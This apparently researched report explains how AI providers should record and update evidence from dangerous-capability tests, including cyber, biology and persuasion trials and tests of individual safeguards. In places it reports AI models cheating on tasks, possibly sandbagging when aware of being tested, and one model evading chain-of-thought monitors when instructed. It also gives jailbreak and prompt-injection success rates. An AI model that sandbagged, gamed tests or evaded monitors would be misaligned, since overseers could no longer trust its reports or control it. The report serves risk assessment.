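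*Safety Cases* (2024) is more cautious. It points out that even for GPT-2, a weak early model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, it is difficult to rule out that software later built around the model could make it dangerous. Developers who argue that a model is incapable of harm should therefore show a large margin of safety. For the same reason, Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", with protective measures that start below the capability level thought to be hazardous.

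Much of the disagreement is about whether the entry describes the attacker at release or the attacker a year later. Testing against today's attacker is defensible if the provider repeats the test when methods improve or prices fall. A provider that cannot withdraw the model, for example because it has published the weights, should allow for methods that do not exist yet. Loss-of-control entries have no outside attacker to match, since the concern is what the model itself might do with the tools and computing it has.

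Cost is also a much weaker reason to limit tokens than to limit specialists' time. AISI paid about $10 on average, and always less than $60, for an attempt with up to 50 million tokens. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550. A criminal group could afford that, so a provider has little excuse for a smaller testing budget when the risk entry is about cybercrime.

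Irregular proposes choosing the token budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high at small budgets, where almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when extra tokens only prolong hopeless attempts. The lowest-cost budget suits tests of risks from criminals who want a profit. A state that badly wants one particular target would pay more, so tests for a risk entry about such a state should continue past that budget.

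It is often unclear how closely providers match their tests to attackers. One company writes in its framework that its elicitation should reflect the resources of the relevant attackers, and lists fine-tuning, tools and multi-agent systems. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 75% on this criterion because the company did not specify what resources it assumed attackers have or how much compute it used for fine-tuning.

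### What an entry must record

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, compared what eight companies had published about elicitation for models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their methods. The institute found nothing from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. OpenAI said it used custom training and scaffolding "where relevant" but did not specify in which tests.

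A general list of techniques like this is not enough to interpret a particular score. Besides the model version and date, an entry needs the details below for each result.

| Detail | What to write | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| State of the model | Whether refusals were active, and any fine-tuning with its data and computation | Refusals can hide a capability, and fine-tuning can bring it out |
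| Harness and tools | Name and version, tools, and what the model can remember between steps | Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, money, time and turns for each attempt | Three Erdős problems cost more than $300 to solve |
| Attempts | Number per task, whether they were separate, and whether one success is enough | Astra solved one problem in one of three attempts |
| Feedback | What the model learned after a wrong answer | Resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without |
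| Scoring | How testers treated cheating, and how many attempts it affected | Sol's horizon was 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours |
| Limits of the test | Whether the score was still rising at the largest budget, and the length of the longest task | Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least 16 hours" |
| Attacker | Who the testers tried to match, with assumed skills and money | A criminal group and a state need different tests |
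| Signs of test awareness | What testers looked for and found, including in the model's reasoning | A null result may be deliberate |

For the Erdős benchmark, an entry could read: "GPT-6 Astra, pre-release version, solved 2 of 68 problems with one attempt each, no internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. In additional attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, it solved 5 at least once." The entry needs the first sentence so that readers can compare Astra with other models, and the second because the first alone understates what Astra has already done.

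## Repeated measurements and how evidence goes out of date

An entry that records all these details is accurate on the day of the test, but it can become misleading later even if nobody edits it. Evidence goes out of date in five ways: testers find better elicitation methods, the provider changes the model, the test turns out to be faulty or too easy, someone corrects the scoring, or the safeguards and conditions of use change. Each needs a different repair, so a provider that only marks a result "outdated" does not know which one to make.

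### Better elicitation and newer models

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, solved five of the institute's six longest cyber tasks on every attempt. When the institute removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too. A risk entry that called GPT-5.5 unreliable on the sixth task would therefore have gone out of date only because the token budget changed.

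A new test method can also elicit less of a model's capability. When METR moved its tests to different software in January 2026, it ran five models on the same tasks under both systems (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old software, and o3's 50% time horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes after the move. Since scores are lower bounds on capability, a lower score in a repeated test should not replace a higher valid one.

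Changes to the model itself are easy to miss when its name stays the same. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that the model took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer checkpoint (a version saved during development) did so in 6 of 10. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation that includes industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had never completed it. The limit was 100 million tokens both times.

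The rise from 3 to 6 is by itself weak evidence of improvement. If both checkpoints had the same success rate, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time. Completing Cooling Tower matters more, since a single genuine success shows that the model can complete the task.

According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the newer checkpoint is the one Anthropic gave to selected partners on 7 April. The April test results were therefore already out of date for those partners when the results were published. Epoch also explains that some commentators saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because they relied on tests of the earlier checkpoint.

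To separate a gain in elicitation from a gain in the model, testers need to run both the old and new models with both the old and new elicitation methods. Suppose the old model solves 30% of tasks with the old method and 40% with the new one, while the new model solves 45% and 70%. Of the total 40-point rise, better elicitation accounts for 10 points if measured on the old model and 25 if measured on the new one, which leaves 30 or 15 points for the new model. Both calculations are valid, and they differ because the new model gains more from the better method, so the provider should record all four scores. If the old model is still on the market, the provider should also raise that model's lower bound from 30% to 40%, a change it would miss if it compared only the 30% and 70% scores.

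Published results rarely allow such a comparison. *Frontier Lag* tries to explain how a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, could fall to 9.9% through nine downgrades in model and set-up. The downgrade to a weaker harness removes almost half the remaining score, but it also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the harness's share of the loss is unknown. The paper acknowledges this and presents the calculation as an illustration. Repeating old tests can also be impossible. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models in January, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

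### Faulty tests

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 289 minutes, as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. The confidence interval extended past 20 hours, but METR did not think the upper end reflected the model's real ability, because the test had too few long tasks. In January 2026, METR published a new estimate of 320 minutes.

The number of tasks had grown from 170 to 228. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the description, the estimated human time or both for 53 of the 155 it kept. About a third of the retained tasks therefore differed from the versions used for the old score. Most of the removed or changed tasks had confusing descriptions, were easy for models to cheat on, or had errors in their scoring programs.

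METR's time horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes on the old tasks with the old software, 270 on the old tasks with the new software, and 320 on the new tasks with the new software. The software change therefore lowered the estimate by 7% and the new tasks raised it by 19%, although random variation between runs could account for much of either figure. METR also thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which changes what the time horizon measures. A register should not put the 289 and the 320 in one series as if the model had improved.

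Adding more long tasks made the estimate more precise. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. However, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and relied on estimated times for the rest.

### What a saturated test can still show

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can't distinguish between them. The maximum may be well below 100%, because faulty items can be impossible to solve. A provider that waits for scores near 100% before replacing such a test would never replace it. ExploitGym, for example, asks models to turn 898 known software flaws into working attacks, but its developers estimated that this is possible for only 60–70% of the flaws under the test conditions. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as the maximum. A model that succeeds on 292 flaws scores 33% of the total but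 about 50% of what is achievable.

Benchmark saturation hid the difference between GPT-5.5 and the stronger version of Mythos Preview in early comparisons. With newer, harder benchmarks included, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber skills (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Successes on a saturated test remain valid, so they can still show that a model has crossed a threshold set below the test's ceiling. But they don't show how far above the ceiling the model is. One response is to make the test harder artificially, as UK AISI does with its token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that the institute can't calculate time horizons. Making the test harder in this way preserves comparisons between models but understates what each can do, so the resulting scores are better for tracking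 trends than for assigning a risk level.

Another response is to study how models solve the easy tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this on past model releases in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, the researchers took the tasks that the three strongest earlier models had all solved. They had a language model compare pairs of transcripts, using only those in which newer models also solved these tasks. They then used its judgements to predict the newer models' ability on harder tasks that it was not shown.

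For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the method's squared prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than the error from a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the earlier ones. Simpler methods, such as measuring the length and style of the transcripts, did not do significantly better than the baseline. In cybersecurity, the error rose from 0.20 to 0.75 when the researchers removed the models' reasoning from the transcripts, and to 0.79 when they removed the tool calls. Outside testers often cannot see the reasoning of commercial models, so the provider is better placed to use this method.

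The method is a poor basis for lowering a risk estimate. It underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025 when it compared them with models from late 2024. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten periods. Comparisons with older models are least reliable during a sudden advance, when a provider most needs a warning. The method can still help a provider decide which models need harder tests first.

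### Corrected scoring

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves behind its time horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the calculation had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve too shallow. For strong models, the 50% point lies near the edge of the data or beyond it, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

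The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes before the correction, so it should now be between 256 and 320 minutes. The model, the tasks and the attempts did not change.

Other choices in the calculation also matter, especially for the strongest models. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. This happened because failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the same model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

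A mistake like the one corrected in March calls for a new figure, while a reasonable alternative method calls for a wider range around the existing one. METR found that most reasonable alternatives gave results within its confidence intervals, which are already very wide. It could compare them because it had kept the result of every attempt. A provider that stores only the final score has to run the model again to make the same comparison, if it still can.

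### Changed safeguards and conditions of use

A capability score can remain correct while the risk changes. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had opened access to everyone, the test results would have stayed the same, but a risk entry that counted restricted access as a safeguard would have needed a new residual risk level.

Competitors can also change the conditions. *Frontier Lag* notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 through its API on 24 April. GPT-5.5 then completed the simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, the same result as the early Mythos checkpoint. If an entry records marginal risk against the best model already available, its baseline changed that month. Both results measure capability, but safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 may block such attacks, so the provider still has to check how much help an ordinary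 user can get.

### How far published studies trail the models

Providers also cite scientific papers in their entries, since the EU Code requires evidence from outside their own tests. *Frontier Lag*, first posted in May 2026 and revised in September, measured how old the models in such papers are. Its researchers searched an academic database for titles that mention language models and found 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026. They kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task, mainly in medicine, law, coding, education or science. DeepSeek's V4 Flash model extracted the details, and two people checked a sample.

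For each paper, the researchers compared the strongest model tested with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. They used Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points, and it widened by about 4 points a year. The best models improved by roughly 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median paper was about ten months behind the best public model even before publication.

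This figure depends heavily on test dates, which most papers omit. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text stated when testing took place. For the others, the researchers assumed it was 180 days before publication. The median gap rose to 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 if they assumed a full year. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median was 3.52, but these papers are not typical, since 28% of the medical papers stated a date and only 5% of the coding papers did. The gap is well established, but the missing dates make its size uncertain.

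Papers also often omitted model settings. Of 524 papers on models that can reason before answering, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on or off. Only 1.2% of papers reported every setting that applied to their model. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

The audit gives providers a reason to check which model was tested, and when, before they cite a claim such as "AI cannot do this" as evidence of low risk. It does not show that any particular finding would change with a newer model. It covers academic papers, not providers' own tests, and its search missed a substantial share of relevant papers.

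### A rule for dating evidence

The provider should record the date of the runs with each result, because publication can come months later. It should also store the test settings listed in the previous section, the facts below, and the event that would reopen the entry.

| Cause | Facts to store | What reopens the entry | Least work that repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | Method, budget, and transcripts of failed tasks | A new method clearly improves a similar model on a similar test | Rerun the same model on the tasks it failed |
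| New model version | Exact checkpoint, and which users have it | Users receive a different checkpoint | Test the new checkpoint with the old method, then with the best one |
| Faulty or saturated test | Version of the test, list of tasks, highest achievable score | Someone finds faulty tasks, or a model passes nearly all the hardest ones | Remove faulty tasks and recalculate, or add a harder test |
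| Corrected scoring | Every attempt and the version of the scoring program | The test's developers announce a correction | Recalculate from the stored attempts |
| Changed safeguards or conditions | Filters, access rules and the baseline model | Any of these changes | Keep the capability result and re-estimate residual risk |

Reopening an entry does not always require a full new test. METR reports that one time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, including set-up, repairs and checks for cheating. A provider can first check whether the change could move the result across a threshold. Suppose an entry requires stronger safeguards once a model's 50% horizon reaches 4 hours (240 minutes). Opus 4.5's estimate of 320 minutes would still be at least 256 minutes after the March correction, so the decision stands and the provider only needs to update the figure. If the threshold were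 5 hours (300 minutes), the correction could reverse the decision, and the provider should recalculate before relying on the entry.

Fixed calendar reviews, such as the EU Code's six-monthly updates, have the advantage that nobody has to notice a change. They also leave less room for a provider to overlook an inconvenient event. Their weakness is that the right interval keeps changing. If *D* is the time in which a capability doubles and *g* is the growth a provider will accept between reviews, the interval is

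*D × log₂ g*.

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. A provider that accepts 1.5-fold growth between reviews would review every 4.7 months on the first estimate and every 2.7 months on the second. If it reviewed every six months, task length would grow 2.4-fold between reviews on the February estimate. These figures describe successive frontier models, so they suit a risk entry that covers a provider's newest model. An unchanged model improves only through better elicitation, which may be slower.

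The two approaches work best together. Events reopen an entry immediately, and a fixed review date means someone checks the five causes even if nobody has reported an event. That check takes much less time than a new evaluation, so it can happen every three months.

### The rule applied to Mythos Preview

Suppose Anthropic's register had an entry for the risk that criminals use Mythos Preview to take over a small company's network, and the entry cited UK AISI's results as its evidence. Under the rule, the entry would have changed several times within two months.

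| Date in 2026 | Event | Cause | Change to the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The first results appear, but partners already have a newer checkpoint | New model version | Label the results "early checkpoint" and mark the current version "test available, not run" |
| 24 April | GPT-5.5 becomes available to developers | Changed conditions | Review the baseline for marginal risk |
| May | The newer checkpoint completes the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 | New model version | Add the new results and withdraw "did not complete Cooling Tower" as evidence about current use |
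| May | The model has now completed both simulations | Saturated test | Treat the results as a lower bound and request a harder test |

The change from 3 to 6 successes barely affects the risk level if attackers can keep trying. Over five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 83% if each succeeds 30% of the time, and 99% if each succeeds 60% of the time. The Cooling Tower result matters more, particularly for any separate entry on industrial systems. Even the April failure was weak evidence of safety there, because UK AISI had noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network rather than the industrial part.

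With a calendar review every six months, the entry could have kept the old Cooling Tower result until October. The event rule would have flagged it in April, although the replacement result was not available until May. During that month, the entry would have shown that nobody had published a test of the version in use.

After the May update, the test row could read: "The checkpoint given to partners on 7 April completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens each. The network had no active defenders. This row should be reopened if the checkpoint, access rules or baseline model change, if a larger budget gives better results, or if a test with active defenders becomes available. The next check is in August 2026."

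## Human trials and expert estimates of harm

A test score is only one input to a risk level, and even a recent, well-elicited score does not show how well people would use the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), models working alone often did better than novices assisted by similar models, so a provider that estimates a novice's chances of success from the model's score may overstate them.

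Researchers can bridge this gap by running a trial that measures uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Where nobody has run a trial, experts can instead estimate what a given score would mean for each step towards the harm.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind with hands-on laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Participants received goals and safety training but no protocols, and worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

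The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
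|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (*P* = 0.059) |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (*P* = 0.025) |
| Success on a typical task, estimated after the trial | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The last row comes from a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. Hong and colleagues built it after seeing how few people had finished, so its results carry less weight than those of an analysis planned in advance. A provider also can't multiply the 1.42 across three tasks to get an uplift of 2.9 for the core sequence, because the same statistical model put that uplift at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

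The trial had only nine completions in total, so its main comparison was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. In the likelihood-ratio terms used earlier, the null result divides the odds that models help this much by only about 1.5.

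The partial results suggest that the models helped somewhat. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more participants with models than without them reached that step, and those with models finished cell culture about six days sooner. Assembling DNA was harder because the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

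A risk entry can cite the trial as evidence that models of mid-2025 did not give ordinary novices a large average advantage at these tasks. The trial doesn't show that models give novices no help, because the intervals allow for more than a doubling. The result also doesn't cover buying materials or setting up a laboratory, since the researchers supplied both. The average is weak evidence about unusually able or persistent people, who may matter more for this risk. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

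The trial is also limited by the models it used. The newest were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which participants received only in the last weeks. For a model released in 2026, the laboratory step should be marked "test available, not run", with the 2025 result listed as indirect evidence.

Zhang's trial gives a very different number because its tasks were done on a computer. On eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with internet access only (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed this comparison. The two trials are compatible if models help much more with finding and using information than with handling cells. An entry should therefore attach Zhang's figure to the planning steps of the risk model and the figures from Hong and colleagues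 to the laboratory steps. Zhang's trial is also relevant to the safeguard row, because 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

### Persuasion

Trials provide much better evidence on harmful manipulation than benchmarks, which hardly test it directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

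The models moved opinions more than every group of human persuaders did. Their lead was 8.2 points over random members of the public, 5.6 over the best performers in a persuasion tournament, 5.9 over professional canvassers and 4.6 over elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Even after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they trailed by 4.1 points.

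The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the model raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues traced much of the models' advantage to volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Limiting length and speed is therefore a possible safeguard supported by trial evidence, although it would make an assistant less useful for other users.

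Persuasion also increased with the number of checkable claims per conversation, which explained 89% of the variation across 13 experimental conditions. A provider could automatically count such claims in a new model's conversations as a stopgap indicator between trials. A low count would be only weak evidence that the model is not persuasive, because 13 conditions are few and a model might learn to persuade in some other way.

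The size of the effect depends on when one measures it. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the opinion experiments. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A risk model about a vote the next day should use the 12.9-point figure, and one about lasting changes of opinion should use the 1.9-point figure. A point on the scale is a small change in how strongly someone agrees, so neither figure can be read as a number of votes.

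The resulting entry has strong evidence on one step and little on the others. The participants were paid volunteers who agreed to talk for a median of 14 minutes. We don't know how many people would do so with a stranger's chatbot, and the EU Code's concern with large populations and powerful decision-makers depends partly on that. The experiments also can't be rerun overnight for each new model, as a benchmark can.

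### How experts turn a score into a probability

Murray and colleagues describe a way to estimate the steps that no trial covers. They first estimate each factor without AI, using past incidents and case studies. They split the chance of success into steps small enough for an expert to judge, but stop before the steps become so specific that experts picture one route and overlook others. To test this stage, they gave a cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. The test used only one reviewer, but a provider could easily run the same check.

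Next, they choose about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty for each factor. For each task, experts assume it is the hardest one a model can reliably solve and estimate the factor for a criminal group with full access to that model. They give a range for each estimate and their confidence that the true value falls within it. They then discuss the estimates and revise them privately. The results form a curve that maps a new model's score to a probability.

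If an attacker must complete every step, the chance of success is the product

*P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ*,

where each *p* is the chance of completing that step after the earlier ones. If either of two independent routes is enough, the chance is *1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)*. With a 30% chance of getting in by a deceptive email and a 20% chance through a software flaw, an attacker who tries both gets in 44% of the time. Yearly harm is then the number of attackers times attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success.

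Because every factor is uncertain, a Monte Carlo simulation draws one value for each from an expert's range, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times across the experts. The result is a spread of possible yearly damages.

### A pilot study on malware

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the group had asked the central question about a single step in a criminal group's attack on a large American company. The step was creating and deploying malicious software after a deceptive email had worked. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without a model at 25%. In a two-hour online workshop, cybersecurity experts estimated how that chance would change if a model could solve each of five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

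The experts thought the models of the time raised the chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. The wide range came mostly from a split between the two discussion groups. For the hardest task, the three remaining experts in one group gave 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in the other both gave 38%. The average, 58%, is at least 12 points from every expert's answer.

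The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them greatly. The second thought the exercises were too tidy to resemble real attacks. Both groups accepted the score but disagreed about what it meant, so a more precise score would not have resolved their disagreement.

The sample was also very small. Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and seven estimated every task. The researchers then excluded two people for misreading the question. Some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Others were unsure whether the model could solve a task once or every time. The later method defines "solve" as succeeding more than nine times in ten and gives experts weeks instead of minutes.

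In the larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine experts estimated all the factors of one scenario. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more on harder tasks. For all nine scenarios, the researchers used language models as simulated experts, which gave lower estimates of total risk than the human experts did. The results suggest that the AI models available at the time raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

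### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose criminals attempt the attack in the pilot 100 times a year, a deceptive email works 30% of the time, and a group that has installed its software reaches its goal 40% of the time. These three figures are invented. Only the middle row for malware uses the pilot's estimates, which are 25% without a model and 38% or about 72% with a model that solves the hardest task.

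| | No model | Lower expert group | Higher expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive email works | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Malware works | 25% | 38% | 72% |
| Group reaches its goal | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Successful attacks a year | 3.0 | 4.6 | 8.6 |
| Added by the model | – | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Share of help that safeguards must block | – | 93.6% | 98.2% |

The last row assumes the earlier tolerance of 0.1 added attacks a year. A provider whose safeguards block 95% of the model's help would meet that tolerance if the lower group is right and exceed it almost threefold if the higher group is right. At the average estimate of 58%, the model adds about 4 attacks a year, so the safeguards must block 97.5% of its help. The provider would then exceed the tolerance without learning why the experts disagree.

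### Objections and replies

The steps are not independent, since a skilled attacker is likely to succeed at all of them. Murray and colleagues argue that the steps' probabilities can still be multiplied because each estimate assumes the earlier steps have succeeded, which is valid if experts really reason that way. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that the method does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. In the example, 50% more attempts would raise the higher group's figure from 8.6 to 13 successful attacks.

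They also concede that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average and miss rare, extreme outcomes, which they would model separately. This is a serious gap for biological weapons, where one event could outweigh all the others. Poor elicitation is another, because it lowers the scores used in every scenario. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of under-elicitation would outweigh any other factor if someone added it to the calculation.

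In a LessWrong post arguing for more work on risk modelling, Jan and Charbel address the objection that there is no failure data for unprecedented catastrophes. They expect AI progress to remain continuous, which would let people measure capabilities and update their estimates. This would not work if a capability arrived suddenly. They have no comparable answer to the problem that estimates by experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in prediction tournaments) can differ by a factor of 100.

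The most basic objection is that nobody knows whether the estimates are accurate. The biology trial allows a rare check because specialists and superforecasters had predicted its results. They expected 27% of participants with models and 12% of those without to complete the core sequence, or about 21 and 9 people, but only 4 and 5 did. Their prediction for people with models was clearly wrong. The predicted ratio of 2.25 was more consistent with the results, since it lies just inside the pooled interval of 0.69 to 2.35. But cell culture went much better than the researchers had anticipated, so a provider can't correct for such errors by lowering every estimate.

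Murray and colleagues plan to register predictions before future uplift trials in cybersecurity. They also suggest comparing forecasts with attack data, though models and attacks change so fast that it is hard to attribute a trend to a particular model. They argue that numerical estimates are useful even if the first ones are wrong, because written figures such as 38% and 72% show where people disagree.

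However, building one risk model this way can take specialists up to a month of part-time work, and few people know both AI and a field such as virology. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus on the state of the art in risk modelling, although the EU Code requires providers to use it. They also find it hard to get well-calibrated estimates from specialists, meaning estimates in which events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

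A provider that uses expert estimates should therefore record each expert's figure and reasoning, the benchmark score behind it and the date, not just the average. In the invented example, the entry would show both malware figures, 38% and 72%, with the required safeguard strength beside each. It would also describe the trial that could decide between them. The trial could not have criminals work on realistic malware tasks, but security students of similar skill could attempt them in an isolated network, half with the model and half without.

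## Tests of individual safeguards

In the invented malware example, the safeguards had to block 93.6% to 98.2% of the model's help, depending on which experts were right. A provider can compare its own safeguards with such a figure only after someone has tested them, and the result depends on what the testers measured.

### Four measurements

A safeguard's catch rate is the share of harmful requests it stops, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless requests it stops. A classifier, a program that scores messages for signs of harm, blocks any message that scores above a cut-off the provider chooses. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates, so a catch rate means little without the false-block rate at the same cut-off.

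False blocks can far outnumber correct ones because few requests are harmful. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a classifier blocks 95% of those and 0.5% of the rest. It then blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Customers will complain, and the provider may make the classifier less strict.

Testers also need to know how much harmful use passes through the safeguard at all. A filter that reads one conversation at a time can miss a request that someone has spread over several. If a share *v* of harmful use passes through the safeguard and it catches a share *h* of that, its overall strength is

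*c = v × h*.

With *v* = 95% and *h* = 98%, *c* is 93.1%, which falls short even of the lower requirement in the malware example.

An unchanged safeguard can start to miss some harmful behaviour when the model changes. OpenAI uses monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A catch rate measured on Sol therefore does not show how well the monitors work on Astra.

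The fourth measurement is the time and skill that testers need to find a failure. Each measurement can feed a different key control indicator:

| Measurement | Key control indicator | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Minimum share of harmful test requests stopped | Kinds of request that nobody put in the test |
| False-block rate | Maximum share of harmless requests stopped, at the same setting | Users who give up without complaining |
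| Share of harmful use inspected | Minimum share of traffic inspected, with a list of uninspected routes | Routes that nobody has listed |
| Testers' time and skill | Minimum hours of expert work per failure found | Attackers who buy or copy a method instead of finding one |

According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's framework similarly requires the company's internal Safeguards Report to list the measured effectiveness of safeguards, the residual risk and notable limitations.

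### Figures from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Some of this improvement may come from the design of the tests. The system card explains that OpenAI's fixed jailbreak sets contain prompts that attacker programs wrote to defeat earlier models, so earlier models do badly on them.

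OpenAI took half the prompts in each fixed set from an attacker it hadn't used in training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to resist the attackers it trained against. The tests cover only the model's own refusals, without the classifiers that surround it in normal use, so the 8.5% isn't an estimate of how often real attackers succeed.

A second kind of test lets the attacker adapt over several turns. OpenAI scores it by attacker budget. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The budget matters even when the model resists nearly every attempt. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injection attacks, up from 96.23%. If attempts were independent, it would withstand 100 in a row 81% of the time and 1,000 in a row only 12% of the time. A control indicator should therefore state the number of attempts along with the rate.

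There is less evidence on false blocks. OpenAI's tests found that Astra refuses harmless requests less often than its predecessors, but they covered only the model. *Path to Astra* warns that the whole system's extra checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work, but gives no rate. A provider that copied these figures into its register could fill in the first row of the table but not the second.

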